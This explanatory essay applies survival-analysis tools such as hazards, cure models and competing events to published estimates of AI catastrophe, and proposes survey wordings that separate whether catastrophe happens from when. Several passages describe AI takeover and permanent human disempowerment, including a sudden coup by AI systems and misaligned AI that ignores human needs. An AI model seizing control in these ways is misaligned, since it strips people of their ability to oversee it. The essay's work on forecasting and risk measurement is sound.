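# Separating disagreement about whether AI catastrophe happens from disagreement about when

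## Why a probability of AI catastrophe needs a date

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it ends in catastrophe, or p(doom). Catastrophe here means roughly that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity. Published estimates range from near zero to 99.99%. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how dangerous AI is. But each estimate mixes an opinion about whether the catastrophe ever happens with an opinion about when, and two people can share one of these opinions while differing widely on the other. Statisticians know this problem from survival analysis, the study of how long it takes until something happens, such as a patient relapsing or a machine part breaking. Their methods apply to AI forecasts with little change.

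### The numbers of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

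Higher figures from other researchers soon circulated. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two of them beside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, and the statement that Klainerman cites has no date in it. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, on the condition that no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. (The Williams figure is second-hand; Klainerman took it from the news site BeInCrypto.)

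One person could hold all three views at once, so ranking them as 10, 50 and 70, from calm to alarmed, would mean very little. For example, someone might give a 20% chance that nobody regulates AI or slows it down, and a 70% chance of extinction within three years if so. That alone makes a 14% chance of extinction within three years, which satisfies "more than 10% within the next decade". If the same person expects extinction eventually in 90% of the unregulated futures and 40% of the others, their overall chance of extinction, with no date attached, is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%. Hubinger, Irving and Williams may well disagree with each other, but we can't tell from these three numbers.

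In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives "about a 50% chance we all die" and adds that our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. Those years are the period in which people still have a choice, not a forecast of when anyone dies, since an irreversible mistake in 2030 might take decades to kill people.

Hubinger's date was misreported within the month. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The slip is understandable because Coxon's "end of the decade" and Hubinger's "next decade" come from the same exchange, and Fortune (2026) printed them in consecutive paragraphs. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By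 2036*, makes the reverse mistake by attributing Hubinger's ten-year horizon to Coxon.

If the risk stayed the same from year to year, a 10% chance by September 2036 would come to about 4% by the end of 2030. (This is arithmetic on Hubinger's figure, not Hubinger's forecast.) So the misquotation more than doubles the stated risk by the end of 2030, even though it leaves the 10% unchanged.

Most of the famous estimates have no date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside three undated ones: 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control (Scribner,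 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three different figures for AI risk within about a week in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that AI takeover is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". In a lecture reported by Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Christiano gave "maybe 20 percent" within a year for a broader outcome, that misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to go about life normally. In the same lecture, he gave "something like a coin flip" for a takeover if developers build AI as fast as they can. He gave no date for that figure, though Wilkins's opening sentence places it "over the next year or so". The three figures don't contradict each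 other, because they differ in the outcome, the time period or the condition they assume.

Shendruk would call all of this wasted effort, because p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" and rests on no data. Hinton more or less agrees. Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". This is a serious objection to trusting the numbers, and adding a date doesn't answer it. But without a date, readers can't tell exactly what is being guessed. Shendruk's own article lists the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's p(doom) as above 95%, with no date, and also reports a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the highest median for any group was 4.75% by 2100. Part of that gap is surely real disagreement, but we can't tell how much comes from the missing date. Events can also count against a dated forecast, whereas humanity's survival to 2100 would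 be only weak evidence against a 50% estimate with no deadline.

### Six quantities

Here, *t* is the number of years since the day of the forecast. A forecast's *horizon* is the date by which the forecaster predicts the event will or will not have happened.

Hubinger's figure can be written as F(10) > 0.10, where F(t) is the *cumulative incidence*, the probability that the event has happened by time t. F cannot fall as t grows, so nobody can consistently give a probability of 10% by 2030 and 5% by 2036.

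The *survival probability* S(t) is the chance that the event has not happened by time t. The summary line of the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent", which is a survival probability. S(t) equals 1 − F(t) as long as no competing event, such as extinction from another cause, can happen first.

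The *hazard* h(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t, given that it has not happened before. Christiano's figure for the next year is close to a hazard because it covers a short period starting now, but it is a probability, and a hazard is a rate per year. A steady rate of 0.105 per year produces a 10% chance over one year. The two numbers are nearly equal for small risks but differ more for large ones, and a hazard can exceed 1. At a steady rate of 2 per year, the chance that the event does not happen within a year is about 14%.

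An estimate of the risk in the coming year also doesn't determine the risk in later years. If Christiano's 10% applied every year, the chance of a takeover within ten years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all the danger lay in the coming year, the chance would stay at 10% over any longer period. The one-year figure gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

Adding up the hazard from now until time t gives the *cumulative hazard* H(t), the area under the hazard curve. It leads straight to the survival probability:

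S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The reason is that if we divide the time into many short steps of length Δ, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. The chance of surviving one step is about 1 − h·Δ, which is almost exactly exp(−h·Δ). Multiplying these exponentials adds their exponents, which sum to −H(t). For example, a hazard of 2% a year for ten years and then 1% a year for thirty gives H = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Survival over the forty years is therefore exp(−0.5), or 61%, and the cumulative incidence is 39%.

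The last two quantities separate whether from when. The *ultimate probability* π is the probability that the event ever happens, or that it happens before some stated and very late date. (The letter has nothing to do with circles.) The *timing distribution* G(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, given that it happens at all. It starts at 0 and climbs to 1. Together they give back the cumulative incidence:

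F(t) = π·G(t)

Irving's 50%, taken at face value, is an estimate of π. Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of π multiplied by G(10), and we can't recover either value from it because many different pairs give the same product.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence | F(t) | Probability that the event has happened by t | π·G(t) |
| Survival probability | S(t) | Probability that the event has not happened by t | exp(−H(t)); 1 − F(t) with no competing event |
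| Hazard | h(t) | Rate of the event at t, given that it has not happened before | Slope of F(t), divided by S(t) |
| Cumulative hazard | H(t) | Hazard added up from now to t | −ln S(t) |
| Ultimate probability | π | Probability that the event ever happens | 1 − exp(−H(∞)) |
| Timing distribution | G(t) | Probability that the event has happened by t, given that it happens at all | F(t) / π |

### Why a steady risk ends in certainty

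Someone who thinks AI carries a small, steady risk each year may not notice that, with no competing event, this makes catastrophe eventually certain (π = 1). With a constant hazard c above zero, the cumulative hazard c·t grows without limit, so the probability of survival falls towards zero. The size of c changes only how long this takes. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 52% after 74 years. At 0.1% a year, it is 63% after a thousand years and 99% after five thousand.

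Anyone who thinks that humanity might never suffer an AI catastrophe therefore has to believe that the hazard fades fast enough for its total over all future time, H(∞), to stay finite. This is because the ultimate probability of catastrophe is π = 1 − exp(−H(∞)). A π of 10% corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.11, 50% to 0.69, and 90% to 2.3. A hazard that starts at 5% a year and halves every ten years adds up to 0.72, which makes π about 51%.

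Catastrophe can be certain to happen eventually even if the hazard falls towards zero. A hazard of 1/(10 + t), with t in years, is 10% a year now, 5% in ten years and 1% in ninety. The probability of survival is then 10/(10 + t), which is 10% after ninety years, 1% after 990, and keeps falling towards zero. A hazard of 10/(10 + t)² also starts at 10% a year, but it falls to 2.5% after ten years and 0.1% after ninety. Its total over all time is exactly 1, so π, the probability that catastrophe ever happens, is only 63%.

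If π is the probability of catastrophe by a late date, such as the year 3000, instead of over all time, a steady hazard no longer makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard adds up to a finite total by that date. The value of π then depends heavily on the date chosen, so anyone who quotes π has to quote the date too.

A hazard can fade without anything in the world getting safer. Think of patients after an operation that cures some of them and not others. In the early years many relapse. Later, few do, because most of those still well are the ones whom the operation cured. No individual's health has improved; the mix of survivors has changed. Statisticians call this a cure model, and F(t) = π·G(t) is its simplest form. The corresponding hazard is

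h(t) = π·g(t) / (1 − π·G(t))

where g(t) is the slope of G(t). A forecaster who is unsure whether AI catastrophe is in store at all reasons in the same way about a single world. Each quiet decade makes it more likely that this is one of the worlds where the catastrophe never comes.

### Three pairs of forecasters

Six hypothetical people make forecasts at the end of 2026. For simplicity, each person's timing distribution has a half-life of m years. If the catastrophe happens at all, it has an even chance of coming within m years, an even chance of coming within the next m years if it hasn't come by then, and so on. The probability that it comes within t years, given that it happens at all, is therefore G(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m). The example assumes no competing event.

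| Forecaster | π | m (years) | By end of 2036 | By end of 2100 | By end of 3026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 10 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Bert | 40% | 200 | 1% | 9% | 39% |
| Carla | 43% | 20 | 13% | 40% | 43% |
| Dan | 10% | 20 | 3% | 9% | 10% |
| Edith | 20% | 10 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Frank | 90% | 200 | 3% | 20% | 87% |

Anna and Bert both give AI catastrophe a 40% chance of ever happening. Anna expects it soon or not at all, while Bert thinks it could take centuries, so Anna's probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 40% and Bert's is 9%. Their hazards, meaning the yearly chance of catastrophe if it hasn't happened yet, also differ. Anna's starts at 2.8% a year, about twenty times Bert's. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, Anna thinks the danger has almost passed, and Bert's hazard is then about four times hers.

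Carla and Dan agree about when an AI catastrophe would happen but disagree about how likely it is. Carla's probability is 4.3 times Dan's at every horizon, so their figures don't converge at later dates. Their figures for 2100 are 40% and 9%, the same two figures as for Anna and Bert. An interviewer who asked only about 2100 couldn't tell that Anna and Bert disagree about timing, while Carla and Dan disagree about whether AI is that dangerous.

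Edith and Frank disagree more than any other pair in the table, but the same interviewer would report that they agree, since both give 20% by 2100. Edith thinks that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe permanently and that most of the risk falls in the coming decades. Frank thinks catastrophe is nearly certain but will probably take a long time to arrive. If both reached 2100 having learned only that the catastrophe had not happened, the hazard Frank assigned would be about thirty times Edith's.

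Asking about a much later date distinguishes these cases. For catastrophe by 3026, Anna and Bert give almost the same probability, Carla's and Dan's probabilities differ by the same ratio as before, and Edith gives 20% while Frank gives 87%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration asked skeptics and concerned experts about both 2100 and the next thousand years, so its results can be analyzed this way, unlike the statements of September 2026.

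The same ambiguity arises when one person changes their mind. Suppose a forecaster's probability of catastrophe by 2100 rises from 9% to 40% after a year of fast progress in AI. The forecaster may have moved from Bert's view to Anna's, now thinking the same catastrophe will come sooner, or from Dan's view to Carla's, now thinking catastrophe is far more likely to happen at all. Nobody can tell which from the two figures for 2100.

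## Defining the event, the alternatives and the clock

A second question about a much later date would show whether the forecaster had revised the chance of the catastrophe ever happening or its timing, but only if both answers concern the same event and count time from the same day. An interviewer therefore has to settle what counts as the catastrophe, which other outcomes would rule it out, and the date from which time is counted before asking for any number.

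### Which catastrophe

Extinction is the simplest event to define, and its date is the day the last person dies. But if two forecasters both expect an AI released in 2030 to take forty years to kill everyone, the one who dates the catastrophe by the point of no return will say 2030 and the one who dates it by the last death will say 2070, and they may never notice that they expect the same events.

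*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), which reports the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, counts unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction as a catastrophe. Collapse means that world output stays below $1 trillion a year (about 1% of its 2022 level), or that fewer than a million people are alive, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100. The million-year requirement excludes disasters from which humanity recovers. It also means that survivors could date the start of a collapse but could not confirm for tens of thousands of generations that it was permanent.

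This definition leaves out many of the outcomes that worry people. If AIs took control of every government and army, ran a booming economy and left a few million humans alive, that would not count. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely but mass death is not would give a low probability and look like a skeptic.

Deaths are easier to observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts and superforecasters that defined a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than a tenth of the people alive at its start. This dates the catastrophe to within five years, and there are survivors to record it. But humanity could recover and then suffer another, so a forecast has to be about the first one. The definition also excludes a bloodless takeover, and even an extinction that happens slowly because people stop having children.

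The probability of a catastrophe depends heavily on the threshold used to define it. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event before the end of 2050. The median for the death of 10% of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The comparison is rough because the 62% estimate was not conditional on either pace of progress, but it is still about twelve times the higher of the other two figures.

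Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good, is the hardest of these events to put a date on. It might happen in an afternoon, through a coup by AI systems, or gradually, as companies, armies and governments hand over one decision after another because the AI is faster and cheaper. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) call the first kind of risk decisive and the second accumulative. An accumulative loss of control has no clear date, so people could disagree about when it happened even in hindsight, as historians still do about the fall of the Roman Empire.

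Survival analysts can handle events whose exact time is unknown. A doctor who finds a tumour at a check-up knows only that it appeared since the previous check-up, and that is enough to estimate a hazard. Forecasters could treat disempowerment the same way if they agreed on a test, such as whether governments could still shut down the largest AI systems, and on the years in which to apply it. The result in 2050 would still not show whether any loss of power was permanent.

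Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants by what year, if ever, they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Every participant can answer that with a year. However, the change need not be permanent or harmful to count, and some participants might welcome it.

A vaguer definition makes it impossible to date the event. Grace, Sandkühler and their co-authors surveyed AI researchers about outcomes "as bad as human extinction", and between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of them, depending on the wording. The answers give some indication of how worried researchers are, but we can't draw a hazard curve from them, because "as bad as" specifies only how terrible an outcome is, and two researchers may have completely different events in mind.

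Any definition of the event has to stay the same at every time horizon. In the 2023 study, the thousand-year question covered a broader set of harms than the question about 2100, which matters when judging how much the two groups agreed.

### What else can happen first

Human extinction from another cause, such as an asteroid impact, is a *competing event*, meaning that it makes an AI catastrophe impossible if it happens first. Humanity might also reach a condition in which AI can no longer cause a catastrophe, which counts as a competing event in the calculation too.

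Competing events change how a hazard turns into a probability. The *cause-specific hazard* h(t) is the rate at which the AI catastrophe happens at time t, given that neither it nor a competing event has happened before. The cumulative incidence F(t) is still the probability that the AI catastrophe has actually happened by t. To get it, we multiply the hazard at each moment u by the probability that humanity is still exposed at that moment, and add up the results:

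F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u)·S(u) du

S(u) now has to mean the probability that neither event has happened by time u. If the AI hazard is a constant a and the competing hazard a constant b, then S(u) = exp(−(a + b)·u), and the sum comes to

F(t) = a/(a + b) · (1 − exp(−(a + b)·t))

The part in brackets is the probability that something has happened by t. The fraction a/(a + b) is the probability that it was the AI catastrophe.

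If AI catastrophe has a constant hazard of 0.2% a year and nothing else can cause extinction, its probability over 100 years is 18.1%. Adding a hazard of 0.1% a year from other causes of extinction lowers this only slightly, to 17.3%. Over an unlimited period, the other causes lower the probability of AI catastrophe from 100% to two thirds, because in a third of cases something else kills everyone first.

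If a 1% chance each year of reaching lasting safety replaces the other causes, the ultimate probability becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or one sixth.

| Competing event (AI hazard is 0.2% a year throughout) | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Extinction from other causes, 0.1% a year | 2.0% | 17.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
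| Lasting safety, 1% a year | 1.9% | 11.6% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Three people whose views matched these rows would agree about how dangerous AI is in any year when humanity is still exposed to it, and would give almost the same forecast for the next decade. Yet one of them would put the ultimate probability of catastrophe six times as high as another, because they disagree about humanity's prospects of leaving the danger. A listener would naturally mistake this for a disagreement about AI itself. These forecasts of whether catastrophe ever happens depend on both the danger and how humanity might leave it.

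Ignoring competing events would also make us underestimate the AI hazard. We would infer a hazard of about 0.12% a year from the 11.6% in the last row, instead of 0.2%.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, lasting safety requires an AI whose goals match human flourishing and that keeps correcting those goals as it learns more. The extinction hazard is then zero, and humanity survives indefinitely. Reducing the AI hazard to a steady 0.01% a year would be a great achievement, but it would not count as lasting safety. At that rate, the model's expected time to extinction is 10,000 years (one divided by the hazard).

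Separating AI from other causes also requires a rule for when a catastrophe counts as caused by AI. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, against 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also divided each respondent's AI figure by their figure for any cause, and the median ratio was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Others treated the non-AI routes as substantial risks.

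Two people may agree on how likely terrorists are to design a pandemic with an AI's help, but classify it under different causes. Their AI hazards then differ while their total hazards don't, so it is worth asking for the total as well. Most non-AI catastrophes in this survey would not be competing events. A pandemic that kills 15% of humanity, for example, leaves the other 85% exposed to AI, possibly in a more fragile world.

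### Calendar years or years since powerful AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A *state risk* comes from being in some condition, such as Earth's exposure to asteroids, and grows with the time spent in it. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another and ends when the transition is complete. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

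A state risk appears as a plateau on a hazard curve. Its total depends on how long the state lasts, so people who disagree about the duration also disagree about how likely the catastrophe is to happen at all. At 0.2% a year, the total risk is 9.5% if the state ends after 50 years and 33% if it ends after 200. A step risk appears as a hump with a fixed area. A 20% step risk has a cumulative hazard of 0.22, which might be spread as 2.2% a year for ten years or 11% a year for two. Taking the step later delays the hump but doesn't shrink it, unless people use the time to prepare.

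AI could pose both kinds of risk. Growiec and Prettner start their clock when AI takes over the main decisions. In one of their scenarios, the AI doesn't care about people, and they die at once. In another, it fails to value something people need, such as oxygen or fresh water, and they survive until the AI discovers a technology that lets it do without that resource. In a third, extinction risk keeps rising over time as a side effect of economic growth that the AI doesn't restrain. Here their model differs from earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, who treated the development of such AI as a one-off risk.

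If most of the danger comes during a transitional period, it makes sense to count years from the arrival of powerful AI rather than from today. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Forecasts of when AI like this will arrive differ by decades.

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

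These forecasts had changed a lot in less than three months. Before that, even the group's most bullish member gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an evaluation organization, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. Simple extrapolations of recent trends now put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. They could not establish why the model had been so wrong before, which is a reason to be cautious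 about the new dates too.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work, ranging from 2027 to 2047. The 2047 estimate is the median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so some of the gap between it and the AI Futures Project's dates reflects three more years of progress rather than disagreement over the same evidence.

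Two hypothetical forecasters, Gwen and Hugo, agree completely about what powerful AI will do. Both give a 20% chance of catastrophe in the ten years after it arrives, with a constant hazard rate over those years, and no chance before or after. Gwen expects powerful AI to arrive at the end of 2027, and Hugo expects it at the end of 2047.

| Forecaster | By end of 2037 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2057 |
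|---|---|---|---|
| Gwen | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Hugo | 0% | 6% | 20% |

The two forecasters make the same forecast for the years after powerful AI arrives, but they expect it to arrive at different times, so when their forecasts are compared by calendar year, they look like an alarmist and a skeptic until the middle of the century.

Forecasters are uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, which spreads the risk over time. Suppose it arrives at a steady rate of 5% a year, and its arrival has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe at once and otherwise leaves humanity safe for good. Until then, the hazard of catastrophe is 1% a year and the rate of exit to safety is 4% a year, so F(t) = 0.2·(1 − exp(−0.05·t)). A step risk with an unknown date therefore looks just like a state risk with an exit. It also separates into whether and when. The ultimate probability π is the chance that the arrival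 of powerful AI causes a catastrophe, and the timing distribution G(t) is the forecast of when it arrives.

That neatness is easy to lose if a forecast treats "not yet" as "never". Growiec and Prettner compute p(doom) from the probabilities that transformative AI arrives within a set period (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are misaligned at that point (p₃), and that an initially aligned AI can't correct its goals later (p₄):

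p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four to 50% makes p(doom) about 19%. Setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% makes it about 20%. The two look interchangeable, but in the 50% version half of the probability sits on transformative AI not arriving within the period. If it arrives later and the other probabilities stay the same, p(doom) rises to 37.5%, while the other version stays at about 20%. (The later figures are a calculation from the formula, not a result in the paper.)

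Starting the clock at powerful AI also means defining powerful AI as carefully as the catastrophe. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labor. A clock that starts with automation would start 69 years later. Much shorter gaps can matter too. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts METR's report as evidence about automating AI research, but not about how quickly this would lead to AI that beats experts at everything. A shortage of data from other fields might delay that. On this view, the two milestones in the AI Futures Project's forecast could be far apart, and a risk "in the decade after" one could be very different from a risk in the decade after the other.

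Changing the clock doesn't always reduce a disagreement either. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their final median estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. If we assume that the catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's catastrophe median by its powerful AI median gives a risk of about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group, given that powerful AI arrives by 2100. This is a calculation from the published medians, not a finding of the study. The gap is as wide as before. The skeptics may have expected powerful AI later in the century, which would leave less time for a catastrophe, and the figures for 2100 can't rule that out.

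But participants' forecasts of when AI would displace humans as the primary force suggest another explanation. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Many skeptics seem to have expected a very long interval between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. Some argued that causing severe harm would also take strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. On their view, humanity would live with powerful AI for centuries rather than pass through a short period of danger.

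### Forecasts that assume a policy

Lifland and colleagues give dates that apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for one. If governments and companies took their advice, a superhuman AI researcher might well not appear in 2027, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. For an overall forecast, we would also need to know how likely a slowdown is and when such an AI would arrive if one happened. Two people who agree with the whole post could still give dates years apart because they disagree about whether politicians will act.

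The assumption of no intervention may not hold. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction is much weaker than a slowdown, but the chance of stronger measures is not negligible.

A policy can change any part of a forecast. A pause that goes unused delays a step risk but does not change π. A pause in which researchers learn to control AI also lowers π. Any pause gives other causes of extinction more time to occur first.

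The institute's forecasts under slow and rapid progress give some idea of which effect experts expect. For an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, the medians under slow progress were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress they were 1%, 5% and 10%. If rapid progress only brought the same catastrophes forward, the slow-progress figures should eventually catch up, but the ratio is five to one for both 2050 and 2100. So the experts apparently thought that slow progress either prevents catastrophes or delays many of them beyond 2100.

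The difference between 10% and 2% does not measure the benefit of slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because AI turns out to be hard to build, in which case AI may stay weak for a long time whatever governments do. If AI is easy to build and a law slows it down, the danger would still be there whenever the law failed. Another problem arises when the condition depends on events. Some respondents expected warning events to trigger protective rules before a catastrophe became that large. If strict rules tend to follow frightening accidents, the worlds with strict rules will include many of the most dangerous ones, and the probability of catastrophe could be higher given strict rules than without them, even if the rules help. Similarly, people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't, because they were at higher risk to begin with.

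Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast alone about whether any action would change it. The question has to specify the action and when it starts, for example a two-year international pause beginning in January 2028, and ask what would happen if governments imposed it on the world as it then stands. If the condition is only "if AI is regulated", each forecaster will imagine a different law and different circumstances in which it passed.

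## Asking questions that reveal a hazard curve

An interviewer who has settled the event, the starting date and any assumed policy can still ask for the numbers in several ways, and some of them reveal much more about timing than others. Two of the hypothetical forecasters from the first section show how much the choice matters. Bert gives AI catastrophe a 40% chance of ever happening but thinks it could take centuries. Dan gives it a 10% chance and expects it within decades if it comes at all. If someone had put six kinds of question to them at the end of 2026, their answers would have been:

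| Question | Bert | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2100 | 9% | 9% |
| Chance by the end of 2036, 2100 and 3026 | 1%, 9%, 39% | 3%, 9%, 10% |
| Year in which the chance reaches 5%, and 25% | 2065, 2309 | 2046, never |
| 100% split between 2027–2036, 2037–2100, later, never | 1, 8, 31, 60 | 3, 6, 1, 90 |
| Chance that it ever happens; if it does, years by which it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened | 40%; 2109, 2226, 2426 | 10%; 2035, 2046, 2066 |
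| Chance in the next ten years; chance in 2101–2110 if it hasn't happened before | 1.4%; 1.2% | 2.9%; 0.2% |

### One date or several

The simplest wording is "What is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2100?" The respondent has to give only one number, but that number doesn't distinguish Bert from Dan.

A shorter period has the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of them a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths, between 2025 and 2030. These answers are useful for deciding what to work on first, but they don't show whether the experts expected the danger to peak before 2030 or to keep growing.

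In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the AI risk field, answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which included the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question gave only one date, so someone who answered 25% might think that humanity, if it survives until 2100, will be safe afterwards or that it will still be at risk.

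The question also combined extinction and permanent disempowerment, which may happen at very different times. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. In the online discussion of the results, a commenter quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years, so extinction could come long after 2100 even if the takeover came before then.

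The obvious improvement is to ask about several dates: "What is the probability that an AI catastrophe has happened by the end of 2036? By the end of 2100? By the end of 3026?" Each answer is a point on the cumulative incidence curve F(t), and subtracting one answer from the next gives the probability that the catastrophe happens in the years between. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with three dates when it asked about AI killing a tenth of humanity. This still takes little effort, at one number per date, although respondents have to make sure that their answers never fall from one date to the next. The curve remains unknown between the dates and after the last one. If the last date were 2100, Dan's answers would be slightly above Bert's or level with them, and Dan would look like the more worried of the two.

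### Asking for years

An interviewer can also fix the probabilities and ask for the dates: "By what year does the probability of an AI catastrophe reach 5%? By what year does it reach 25%? You may answer 'never'." The Forecasting Research Institute reported forecasts in this form for when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave 25% odds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Three dates are enough to sketch a curve here because most of the experts thought the event was likely and would happen soon.

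It is harder to ask people when their probability of AI catastrophe will reach a given percentage, because for many people it never gets that high. Dan would say 2046 for 5% and "never" for 25%, 50% and 75%. A median skeptic in the 2023 study, who gave 0.12% by 2100, might say "never" to all of them. Lower percentages would work better for skeptics but would tell us little about people who think catastrophe is likely, since their probability might pass 1% within months.

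The survey of AI safety leaders used this form for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median year for a 50% chance was 2033. The 48 people who answered an optional question about a 25% chance gave a median year of 2030. Neither year shows how the curve continues above 50%, so a respondent who is certain that AGI will come and one who gives it a 60% chance of ever coming could name the same two years.

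A fourth format covers the whole future: "Divide 100% between these possibilities: an AI catastrophe happens in 2027–2036, in 2037–2100, after 2100, or never." The respondent has to consider "never" explicitly, and since the shares can't be negative, the cumulative incidence can't fall. Health researchers often let people answer by stacking counters in columns, on a screen or on paper. Counters make the shape of a belief easy to see, but with twenty counters, each is worth 5%, and Dan would have only two to place outside the "never" column. A form for AI catastrophe needs to accept fractions of a percent. This format also takes more effort than the first three, because changing one share means changing another.

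### Whether, then when

The questioner can instead ask directly for the ultimate probability π and the timing distribution G(t). For example, they could ask, "What is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens before the year 3000? Assuming one does, by what year is there a 25% chance that it has already happened? By what year is the chance 50%, and by what year is it 75%?"

The percentages in the second part are shares of the respondent's own probability, so a person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can still answer with three calendar years. The four numbers describe both whether the respondent expects a catastrophe and when, and multiplying the probability from the first part by the percentages in the second gives the cumulative incidence. The drawback is that respondents have to think seriously about when a catastrophe would happen, even though they may think it almost impossible.

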